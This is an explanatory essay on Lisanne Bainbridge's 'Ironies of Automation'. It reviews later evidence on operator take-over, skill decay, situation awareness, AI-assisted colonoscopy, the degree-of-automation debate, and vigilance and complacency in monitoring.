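# Bainbridge's ironies of automation: why automating makes the human role harder

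## What Bainbridge argued in 1983

Automation gives a machine work that a person used to do, but in a chemical plant, a power station or an airliner it seldom removes people altogether. A human operator still watches the controls and steps in when the machine fails or meets conditions it wasn't designed for. Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the problems with this arrangement in *Ironies of Automation*, a five-page article in the control-engineering journal *Automatica*. She argued that automating a process leaves its operator with the hardest and rarest tasks, and takes away the practice and involvement that those tasks require.

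Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected". Engineers automate to depend less on people, but she claimed that the more advanced the control system, the more the operator's contribution may matter. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) borrow the word to criticise their own field, the study of how people work with equipment, and take it to mean a solution that makes its problem bigger. Bainbridge was a little more cautious, writing that automation "may expand rather than eliminate" problems with the operator.

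### Control rooms, cockpits and Three Mile Island

Bainbridge wrote mainly about the process industries, where operators in a control room keep temperatures, flows and pressures at the right values, and she took further examples from the cockpit. She had studied such operators herself for her 1972 doctoral thesis on controlling the electricity supply to electric-arc steel furnaces, which she summarised in *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task* (online 2021). She worked out how operators thought from the order in which they mentioned things as they talked through the job.

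In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania had a serious accident, and investigators found operator errors among the causes. According to Barry Strauch's 2017 review, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, managers, designers and regulators then called for human operators to be removed from such systems. Strauch, who had investigated accidents for the US National Transportation Safety Board, counts Bainbridge among the writers who explained why removing them would make matters worse. He also places her in the tradition of Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who classified operators' behaviour by the skills, rules or knowledge behind it. Bainbridge has rejected that connection. She had long criticised Rasmussen's models for leaving out how a person builds up an overview of a changing situation, which is central to her own argument.

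Aviation researchers had raised similar concerns a little earlier. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA report, Wiener and Curry (1980) doubted that automation could eliminate human error and described accidents that supported this doubt. In one of them, in March 1979, a Nord 262 airliner left Los Angeles with a device that senses a loss of engine power and feathers the propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air. The device was meant to stop a hurried crew from shutting down the wrong engine. A hose in the sensing mechanism broke, the device feathered the propeller of the right engine, which was working properly, and the crew then shut down the left one. The aircraft ditched in the Pacific, and people died.

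Wiener and Curry saw benefits in automation. They credited the ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots who are about to fly into terrain, with a dramatic fall in such accidents since 1974. Much of their report consists of open questions, such as whether people detect failures better when only monitoring or when flying, how fast manual skills fade, and whether periodic practice can preserve them. Bainbridge answered many of these questions three years later, often by argument. She first presented her answers in September 1982, at a conference on man-machine systems in Baden-Baden, West Germany, and revised the paper for the journal in May 1983.

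Bainbridge's paper became better known than Wiener and Curry's. In early November 2016, Strauch found 1,800 citations of it on Google Scholar, against 564 for theirs. He suggests this is partly because her paper was short and covered complex systems in general, whereas theirs covered only aviation. He also suggests that by 1983 people in the field may have been more receptive to the idea that automation could do harm.

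### What the designer leaves behind

Bainbridge began with the designer, who may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient and want to remove them from the system. She saw two ironies in this attitude. One is that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating trouble. She gave no figures. She explained that people who had collected them were reluctant to publish because some types of error may be recorded more readily than others, and investigators may disagree about where an error began.

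The other irony is that designers can automate only what they can work out how to automate, so the operator is left with everything else. These leftover tasks are "an arbitrary collection of tasks", not chosen to suit a person or to fit together, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting them. The argument is based on how design works rather than on a study, and it is hard to fault for any system that still needs an operator.

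Automation leaves the operator with two jobs. The first is to monitor the automatic system, and the second is to call someone more experienced or take over control if it goes wrong. Bainbridge discussed take-over first because its difficulties also arise in monitoring.

### Taking over

Bainbridge cited studies, from a 1974 collection edited by Edwards and Lees, of how experienced and inexperienced operators make a step change, which means moving the output of a process from one steady level to another. An experienced operator makes as few control movements as possible, and the output moves smoothly and quickly to its new level. With an inexperienced operator, the output oscillates around the target. The difference is largely in how well they know the gain, which is how much response a given movement will produce, and the timing. An operator who knows both can act "open-loop", making the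 right movement and trusting the result. An operator who doesn't has to make a movement, wait to see its effect, and correct.

Bainbridge also argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine adjustment of gain and timing. An expert who has spent a long time monitoring may therefore have become an inexperienced operator again. When they take over, they may make the process oscillate, and will then struggle to tell whether the original fault or a misjudged correction is the cause. Every further correction adds to their workload. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong and the process needs unusual handling, so they should be, in her words, "more rather than less skilled, and less rather than more loaded, than average".

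The step-change studies support only part of this argument, because they compared people who had learned the skill with people who had not. Bainbridge cited no experiment for the claim that disuse turns an expert back into a beginner. Wiener and Curry had been more tentative on the same point. They knew of no accident in which lost flying proficiency was a cited factor, though people who trained pilots had told them of perceptible losses among heavy users of automatic equipment.

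An operator who takes over must diagnose the fault as well as steady the process. If the fault is unfamiliar, the operator has to work out a new strategy from knowledge of how the process behaves. Bainbridge saw two obstacles. First, people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. As evidence, she asked readers to consider any subject they had once passed an exam in and not thought about since. Second, people develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked, so they will not retain classroom theory without practical exercises. This led her to worry about later generations of operators, which she reported as "some concern" without naming a source. The first people to monitor automated plants had previously run them by hand, and the new systems were "riding on their skills". Their successors would never have had those skills. Researchers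 now use "deskilling" to mean both losing a skill to a machine and never acquiring it.

The third requirement, a current picture of the process, is the most original part of the paper. Bainbridge called this picture working storage. It holds the results of predictions and decisions the operator has already made, such as what the process will do next, what action that will require, and what can wait. This makes it different from a set of raw readings, or from the short-term memory that holds a telephone number for a few seconds. The picture takes time to build. Bainbridge reported that operators on manual plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly takes over from an automatic system has not had that time, and must act on minimum information if action is urgent. The operator can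 draw on a wide knowledge of the plant only after having time to check and think.

Bainbridge's point about working storage was better supported, since it came from her own research on operators at work. The problem is also distinct from fading skill, because even a pilot or controller in perfect practice, with excellent knowledge of the system, would lack working storage when they had to take over unexpectedly.

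Strauch compares Bainbridge's predictions with accidents, including one on a cruise ship. The captain and staff captain had entered the wrong sea state into the ship's automatic navigation system. When alarms indicated that the ship had reached its turning limit, they raised the limit, which made the steering worse. They then gave the watch to the second mate and left the bridge. Within minutes the ship was turning far more sharply. The mate switched the system off and steered by hand, but his corrections produced larger and larger swings until the ship heeled to 24 degrees. The accident injured 298 of the 4,454 people on board. Strauch matches it to Bainbridge's passage about oscillation, which it closely resembles. But his account does not show that the mate had lost his steering skill through disuse. The mate did not know what settings his seniors had chosen, and he had to find the cause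 while trying to control the swings. The accident is therefore better evidence for Bainbridge's point about working storage than for her point about the decay of manual skill.

### Monitoring a better decision-maker

Bainbridge pointed out that having operators only watch, and call a supervisor if something looks wrong, does not avoid these problems, because the supervisor will be out of practice too. Strauch gives a case from 2010, when an oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan. Controllers in Edmonton, Canada, mistook the alarms for signs of column separation, a break in the flow that extra pressure will close. They called in supervisors, who accepted the diagnosis. The controllers ran the pumps twice, driving more oil out through the rupture. They learned of the rupture only after 17 hours, from an employee at the site.

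People are also bad at watching. Citing Mackworth's vigilance research of 1950, Bainbridge wrote that people can pay effective attention to a display on which little happens for only about half an hour. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and someone has to notice when the alarms stop working. Managers traditionally made operators keep a written log of readings to force them to pay attention, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

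Bainbridge's strongest claim is that when a computer makes the decisions, even an attentive "human monitor has been given an impossible task." The owners of a plant install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working well. In a complex operation, the operator first has to know what correct behaviour looks like. In a batch process, for example, the right temperature changes from minute to minute along a planned path, so the operator needs special training or a special display to recognise a deviation. Checking a computer's decisions is harder still. If engineers can specify a decision fully, a computer will make it faster than a person, weigh more factors and apply more exact criteria. The operator cannot redo the calculation in time to check it, and can only judge at a more general level whether the result looks acceptable.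 But the owners may have brought in the computer precisely because human judgement was inadequate for these decisions, so when the two disagree, the operator has no good reason to prefer his or her own view.

This claim rests on argument rather than a study, and it holds only when the only way to check a decision is to make it again. Some decisions are easier to check than to make, and some bad ones can be recognized by their effects. For example, an operator who could never have computed the best feed rate for a tank can still see that the tank is overflowing. Bainbridge accepted that people can judge whether a computer's decisions are acceptable, and later in the paper she proposed displays to help them do so. She called it impossible for a person to verify in real time that a computer is following its rules correctly, which does not rule out every use of a human monitor.

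She also discussed motivation, though on thin evidence. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual, which she related to the value people place on skill. She considered monitoring one of the worst types of job because it is very boring and very responsible but gives operators no chance to acquire or keep the abilities that the responsibility demands. In her account, workers whose jobs were reduced to monitoring insisted on high pay as the remaining sign of a status that the work no longer justified. She also cited a preliminary 1979 study by Ekkers and colleagues, which found that operators of more controllable processes reported better health, less stress and a stronger sense of achievement. These findings were correlations, and they held whether the control was manual or came from adequate automatic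 equipment, so they do not count against automation as such.

Bainbridge cited no specific accidents. Those Strauch supplies happened later, which makes their fit with her account more impressive than if she had built it around them. But he chose them because they fit, so they cannot show how often automation causes such trouble for operators or how often it prevents it. Over the same decades flying became much safer. Strauch notes that two or three major air transport accidents a year were not unusual in the United States in the early 1980s, while at the time he wrote the country's last fatal jet airliner accident had been in 2013. He partly credits better hardware and software, including automatic warnings of terrain and other aircraft. Automation can create the problems Bainbridge described and still do more good than harm.

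### Remedies and their costs

Bainbridge restated the difficulty as a paradox, in which automation gives the operator a task that is possible only for someone who is already in control. About half of the paper discusses possible remedies. Nearly every one brings a new difficulty, but she did not conclude that engineers should stop automating.

Where somebody must notice a rare event quickly, Bainbridge recommended artificial help, "if necessary even alarms on alarms". But a mass of flashing red lights confuses people, and Wiener and Curry had already counted 188 warnings and caution alerts on the Boeing 707 and 455 on the later 747. Displaying the correct value of each variable next to the actual one should also help, but operators will not watch the display if the computer almost never fails. And if the computer can generate the correct values, it could compare them with the actual ones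 itself. Operators used to computer-generated displays may also lose them in the emergency they were meant for. Bainbridge endorsed a suggestion by Jervis and Pope, two engineers at Britain's electricity generating board, to wire the main instruments directly and keep software displays for the detail.

Bainbridge also argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. A controller that compensates for a developing fault hides it, because the readings stay normal until the controller can no longer compensate. She thought "graceful degradation", or getting worse gradually, was a bad quality to copy in a machine that a person has to monitor, although lists comparing people and machines used to count it as a human advantage. Wiener and Curry described a Boeing 707 whose autopilot disengaged so gently at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic that the aircraft was in a steep spiral before the crew acted,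 and it lost 30,000 feet. Making failures obvious requires more automation, because the control system must also check for unusual movements in the variables it is correcting.

Bainbridge argued that if operators have to monitor a computer's individual decisions, the computer must make them using methods and criteria, and at a pace, that a person can follow. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace the reasoning back to the point of disagreement. She accepted that this may mean giving up the technically most efficient method, which was part of the reason for using a computer. Checking the decisions still takes effort, and she cited a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators kept making the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. She also rejected the common proposal to keep operators alert by artificially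 raising the failure rate, because they would stop trusting the system.

For take-over, the simplest remedy is to remove the need for it by having the plant shut itself down. This works where shutdown is simple and cheap. It does not work for an aircraft in the air. Bainbridge sorted the remaining cases by the time available:

- If the process can safely look after itself for several minutes, the operator can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand.
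- If a failure develops somewhat faster, thoroughly drilled responses can buy time, at the price of frequent practice on a realistic simulator and an understanding of failures good enough to cover every category.
- If a failure runs its course within seconds, only a reliable automatic response will do, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

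The last of these is the paper's firmest recommendation, and it goes against the common practice of naming a human as the final safeguard. Even if the operator had working storage, it would not help in those few seconds.

Bainbridge suggested that operators could preserve their manual skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift. She expected some readers to find this laughable, presumably because the owners had paid for automation that would sit unused during that time. Wiener and Curry had already noticed that many flight crew members regularly turned off the autopilot to stay in practice. But not all airlines encouraged this. In 2013, a Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco after its crew failed to notice that the automatic throttle was no longer holding their speed. Strauch reports that the airline had discouraged even occasional manual flying.

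The last part of Bainbridge's paper considers computers that assist an operator who stays in control. The findings she reviewed were mixed. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single simple loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when the problem was in the aircraft's surroundings, but planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. Automation can therefore support or erode the thinking an operator needs to take over. Bainbridge was more doubtful about computers that give advice. An operator who follows advice reacts more slowly than one who has worked out the sequence of actions alone, and gets no practice in working things out. She speculated that a very clear display might have a similar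 drawback. Memory research suggested that people remember best what they have had to process for meaning, so an operator who grasps the state of the plant without effort may learn little about how it works.

Operators can learn the basic behaviour of a process on a crude simulator, but they need an expensive, realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, and for some foreseen faults nobody knows how the system would behave. Training for extreme situations must therefore teach general strategies and give people practice at solving problems with the information they have. Written procedures are also limited to situations that someone imagined in advance. Plant owners rely on the operator to notice when the procedures don't cover a situation, and Bainbridge thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put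 them in the system "to provide intelligence".

Bainbridge argued that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, "may need the greatest investment in human operator training". She called this "perhaps the final irony", and based it more on the rest of her argument than on any study. In a plant with frequent alarms, operators control the process and think about it every day. Operators who almost never have to intervene don't get this experience, so they must learn the skills for a take-over some other way.

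## Taking over after long reliance on automation

Bainbridge gave two reasons why an operator may handle a take-over badly: a lack of practised skill and a lack of working storage. Later researchers mostly speak of situation awareness instead of working storage. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening in a system, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. These researchers use "out of the loop" for operators who no longer take part in control and so detect and handle failures less well.

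Researchers need different tests for poor manual skill and poor awareness of what the system is doing. Errors mostly reflect skill when people are told in advance that they will be working by hand, but both problems contribute when a failure is unexpected.

### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots had flown 17,844 hours on average, nearly three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the whole route and moves the aircraft on from one leg to the next. All 16 said they had once had considerable training in flying without an autopilot or a flight director, a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make, but only two still practised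 this even sometimes.

Bainbridge expected fine manual control to decay with disuse, but in these pilots it was mostly intact. During the arrival, pilots flying by hand without either aid left their assigned course once in 48 assignments. They strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed seven times and more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude five times. With everything automated, the figures were zero, four and one, and the differences were not statistically significant. Pilots had more trouble in the missed approach, the busy phase when they abandon the landing and climb away. In one of the two hand-flown set-ups, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments, compared with 2 of 32 in the other.

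The results were much worse when the researchers took away the flight management computer and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons. This requires a pilot to follow the progress of the flight and reset the equipment at each point along the route, which none of the 16 still practised. All but one tuned the first beacon correctly and all but one reached it, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment, but they lost track of the flight. Four failed to start a descent that they had read on the chart and spoken aloud. Four did not set the final approach course, seven misplaced the point at which they should abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot made none of the scored errors.

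These pilots lost situation awareness, the knowledge of where the aircraft is and what comes next, even though they knew they were navigating without the computer and were not surprised by a take-over. Maintaining this awareness therefore seems to be a skill that fades like any other mental skill, which makes the two causes of poor take-over less independent than they first appear.

Casner and colleagues also gave each pilot three instrument failures, after secretly disabling the warnings that normally identify them. Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many failed to check the other instruments or to stop the fault from affecting the flight.

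| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Effect on the flight | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 left their assigned altitude | 13 |
| Skewed heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 left their assigned heading | 9 |
| False airspeed on every display | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning | 15 |

The airspeed failure was the most dangerous because no cockpit display gave a correct reading to compare with. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false speed until the control column shook, which warns that the wings are about to lose lift. Fourteen of the 16 lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots resolved the problem after no more than two warnings, while the other half had between four and 13. Pilots who said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings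 in airline training did no better, perhaps because such training covers only a few familiar failures.

About every two minutes, except during the failures, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something else. Their minds wandered 20% of the time under full automation and about 7% when they flew by hand without aids. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76), but mind-wandering had no significant relation to errors in hand-flying. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight when the computer is running it lose the ability to follow it unaided. That is plausible, but the same correlations would appear if inattentive pilots flew worse that day without any long-term loss of ability. With only 16 pilots, a correlation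 of 0.56 is also compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8.

The study did not test the same pilots earlier or compare them with pilots who had flown without automation. It can therefore show that their hand-flying was still good enough, but not whether it had declined. It also cannot show that automation caused the navigation errors, since some of these pilots may never have been good at navigating by beacon. A co-pilot who was in on the experiment withheld the hints a real colleague would give, so an actual crew would probably have caught some of the mistakes.

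A 1971 experiment fills part of this gap. As Casner and colleagues recount, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots kept their well-learned control skills, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills had deteriorated significantly. The two studies contradict Bainbridge on manual control, at least for people who first learned it thoroughly, but support her claim that people keep the knowledge needed for diagnosis only by using it. They provide little evidence about the later generations of operators she described, who might never learn the manual skill properly.

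### Pilots who seldom land

Other studies have found more decay in manual control. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, presented by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues at a 2014 conference, tested 57 Airbus pilots from a major European airline. It compared 27 long-haul captains, who had made an average of 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, with 30 short-haul first officers, who had made an average of 16.6. The researchers had the airline choose nearly all the pilots at random and put the test on their work schedules, because volunteers for such a test tend to be the better pilots. The 747 study used volunteers, so its results may overstate pilots' skill.

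Each of the 57 pilots flew an approach to Munich. After a missed approach, the autopilot failed and the pilot had to land by hand without a flight director. Nine pilots strayed further from the approach path than licensing standards allow. Seven of them were captains, although the captains had more than four times as many flying hours as the first officers. On a combined measure of accuracy, the captains' average error was more than twice that of the first officers.

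The captains were also 20 years older on average, had left flight school 20 years earlier and flew a heavier aircraft, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of recent practice. It isolates the effect of automation even less well, because both groups flew highly automated aircraft and a long-haul captain would make few landings even without an autopilot. Haslbeck and colleagues also describe two earlier studies. In a 1995 simulator experiment by Veillette, airline pilots accustomed to automation strayed further from the ideal path than other pilots did. Ebbatson's 2009 thesis found that skill correlated more strongly with hand-flying in the preceding weeks than with total career hours.

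These results conflict with the 747 study less than they seem to. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, whereas the licensing limit in the Munich test was a deflection of one dot. They also found some "rustiness" in their own pilots, which they compared with findings that Ebbatson and colleagues published in 2010. Manual control probably becomes less accurate without practice, and in some pilots it falls below the licensing standard. But it declines less than navigation and diagnosis do.

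Haslbeck and colleagues cite the loss of Air France flight 447 as a sign of poor manual flying. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost reliable airspeed readings over the Atlantic when ice blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, the aircraft climbed and then stalled, and the crew did not recognise the stall. All 228 people on board died. Poor handling contributed, but the crew also had to work out without warning which readings were false and what the aircraft was doing. In the simulator, almost every 747 pilot who met false airspeed readings also came close to a stall, though most of them could fly well by hand, so it is hard to blame the accident on poor manual skill alone.

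### Doctors who have worked with AI

Most pilots whom aviation researchers study have relied on automation for decades, but hospitals adopted AI recently enough for researchers to measure the same doctors before and after. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) did this at four centres in Poland in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and from then on they used it on some days and not on others.

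The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). This drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

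This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients and the doctors' workload may therefore have differed between the two periods. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers some confounding likely even after the statistical adjustments. She also notes that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

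Another reason for doubt is that doctors using AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may look helpful in randomised trials partly because it has made the doctors in the comparison group worse. But if AI does help doctors while it is switched on, the lower rate could also mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. After adjustment, the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

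Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time alone could not explain their result, because such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in skill within a few months. That argument counts equally against AI having eroded their skill in the same period. They propose that doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI, which a reminder might fix faster than retraining. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal under the study's own title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more benign reading. They argue that doctors shift their effort to other parts of the examination when a tool reliably does one part, and that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill lapse. They recommend regular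 sessions with the AI switched off, much like the manual control in each shift that Bainbridge proposed. Replying to this and other letters, three members of the study team called their work "hypothesis-generating".

Two other studies have not found the decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed detection for three years at a single centre that put the software in half of its examination rooms. It analysed 4,712 matched patients and found that detection without AI held steady. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) reported a prospective trial at three Norwegian clinics. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of examinations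 that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

Among the six experienced doctors, this share went from 28.3% to 26.7% with AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, which after adjustment was not significantly different from the starting point. So the AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but had no clear lasting effect on their performance. The trial cannot rule out a small loss among the experienced doctors. A loss as large as the one in Poland seems unlikely, since the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were at worst about 24% lower than before, whereas the Polish estimate for adenomas was 31% lower. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different software and counted different growths, and three of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did 25 or fewer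 examinations in the last phase. Still, the Norwegian trial was better designed, and the Polish decline now looks more like a local result than a general consequence of working with AI.

### Whether more automation makes failures harder to handle

Designers can usually automate part of a task. A machine can gather information, analyse it, recommend an action or carry the action out, and its degree of automation is how much of this work it does. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the view that a higher degree of automation improves results while the machine works and worsens them when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, by analogy with taller trees falling harder.

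Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by three of them and another colleague. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, ranked the results, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.51 for performance while the automation worked, so more automation usually went with better results. It was −0.34 for performance when people had to resume the task by hand, and −0.29 for situation awareness. The harm was greatest when automation went from analysing information for people to choosing actions for them. In the experiments that compared these two kinds of design, the figure for resuming the task by hand was −0.90. People who still have to choose the action must keep following the situation, which would explain the difference.

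Only nine of the 18 experiments measured how people resumed the task, and most used students doing unfamiliar tasks. Ranking also discards the size of each effect. Some experiments inferred situation awareness from people's errors, so a loss of awareness cannot independently explain those errors.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested whether more automation makes professionals worse at handling its failure. Licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant worked through procedures with a computer system that did none, some or most of the steps. A relief valve then stuck open, and the software could not continue. More automation neither worsened the crews' handling of the failure nor reduced their workload. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the prediction. Jamieson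 and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying findings from simple tasks to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues made five objections:

- The valve failed, not the software that was helping the crew. Software that still works might well help people deal with a broken valve.
- The measure of situation awareness asked operators how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
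- The operators themselves reported feeling more out of the loop at higher degrees of automation, and the experimenters gave this little weight.
- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test a trade-off between routine work and failures.

The objection about situation awareness is the most damaging, because a questionnaire about which readings matter does not capture working storage. The objection about the valve is weaker, because automation often hands over control when a fault elsewhere stops it from working, as when the autopilot on the Air France flight lost its airspeed data. When the argument resumed in a journal's special issue in 2024, even a prominent defender of the lumberjack effect accepted that the stuck valve was a realistic test. She maintained the other objections and added new ones, including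 that the crews would have expected a fault after the first scenario and had no competing tasks.

The experimenters replied that the crews had to deal with several accumulating problems at once, and that some never found the solution even though the valve problem recurred. They had already answered the sample-size objection by adding data from two more scenarios. This larger analysis had a good chance of detecting an effect, but again found none on response time or task performance. They dismissed the operators' own reports as possibly just unease with an unfamiliar system.

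The lumberjack effect is therefore reasonably well supported for novices in laboratory tasks but unproven for trained crews. Its defenders also point to aviation accidents in which experienced pilots were out of the loop. These accidents show that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but a list of accidents leaves out flights in which crews took over from the same automation and landed safely.

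## Monitoring a system that rarely fails

Before operators can take over from failing automation, they have to notice that it is failing. Researchers use three terms for the ways people miss such failures. The vigilance decrement, which occurs with or without automation, is the decline in detecting rare signals the longer someone watches for them, as when a radar observer overlooks a blip in the second hour of a watch. Automation complacency is checking an automated system too seldom or too inattentively, so that the operator misses its failures or notices them late. A pilot who hardly looks at the engine gauges because a computer is monitoring them may be complacent. Automation bias is using a machine's advice or silence as a substitute for checking the available evidence, as when a doctor studies an X-ray but calls it clear because the software marked nothing.

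Bainbridge based her argument mainly on the vigilance decrement. She also claimed, without citing a study, that operators will not monitor automation effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. This is close to what researchers now call complacency.

### Mackworth's clock and the half-hour limit

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers hunting submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more of them as their watches went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Vigilance* (See, 2014) describes the clock test he devised. A black pointer moved 0.3 inches around a blank dial every second, but occasionally moved 0.6 inches instead. People pressed a key when they saw the double jump, which came about 12 times in each half-hour.

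Detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour of a two-hour session and then declined more slowly, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Shalev reports in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that a half-hour break restored performance completely. A telephone call also restored it for a time. Shalev describes the call as a message to try harder, but *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, attributes the benefit to the interruption and reports that urging people to pay attention had no effect. Telling them how well they were doing did help.

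Mackworth's results support the timing of Bainbridge's half-hour limit better than her claim that it is "impossible" to watch effectively for longer. In three typical experiments plotted in the 2025 review, people still detected between half and three-quarters of the signals after 80 minutes or more. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals and found that detection fell by an average of about ten percentage points. Half of that drop occurred within 15 minutes and nearly all of it within 35. The drop was larger when people had to follow a moving pointer, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes.

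Teichner's average is rough. Few studies had measured how well people detected the signals before the watch began, so he used the best result from the first 30 minutes as the baseline. Picking the best result tends to exaggerate the later fall, while averaging over long periods, as many of the studies did, can hide an early fall. Half an hour is still a fair estimate of when most of the loss has happened, though people can continue to monitor after that.

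Signals in Mackworth's clock test came about 24 times an hour, whereas an automatic controller may go months without failing. People generally detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, so his figures probably overstate how many failures the operator of a reliable plant would detect. But a plant also has many displays, and experiments with more complex tasks have had mixed results. The National Academies describe an experiment with three displays in which performance declined from the first signal. In others, with six to 36 sources, performance barely declined over several hours, although people missed signals throughout.

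Researchers also disagree about what declines. People may become less able to tell a signal from its background, or more reluctant to report one when they are unsure. In the 1970s most of the evidence pointed to reluctance, but a 1995 meta-analysis found some loss of ability in most of the 138 experimental conditions it covered. *The vigilance decrement* raises a third possibility, that people stop looking for a while, which the usual statistics can't easily distinguish from the other two. Reluctance may be partly sensible, because participants typically practise with frequent signals and then discover during the test that signals are rare, which makes a doubtful one less likely to be real.

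Watching is hard work, so boredom may not be the only cause of the vigilance decrement. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) measured workload and stress during a standard vigilance task and during another meant to make people respond mindlessly. They concluded that the decrement comes from the limits of effortful attention. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* describes how Brian Shackel, a psychologist taking part in a 1952 sleep-deprivation experiment, avoided this effort. He paced the room counting the clicks and looked for a mismatch between his count and the pointer. His score held up through successive nights without sleep.

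### Missing failures while busy with other work

Bainbridge remarked in parentheses that operators running a plant by hand notice odd behaviour in the variables they are using but may be poor at noticing it in other variables. This point became much more important in later experiments.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports a test of 40 people on a simple flight simulation over four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges. The routine sometimes missed a malfunction, which the participant then had to spot. Its reliability stayed at a constant high or low level for some people and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. People in the constant-reliability groups detected 33% of the routine's failures, compared with 82% for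 those in the variable-reliability groups. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. Other participants, who had only the gauges to watch, caught nearly every failure regardless of the routine's reliability.

People with nothing to do but watch gauges were the best at catching failures, so boredom doesn't fully explain why failures get missed. The people who missed them were busy, and seem to have given their attention to the tasks that visibly needed it. This is a problem for employers, because freeing the operator for other work is one of the main reasons to automate.

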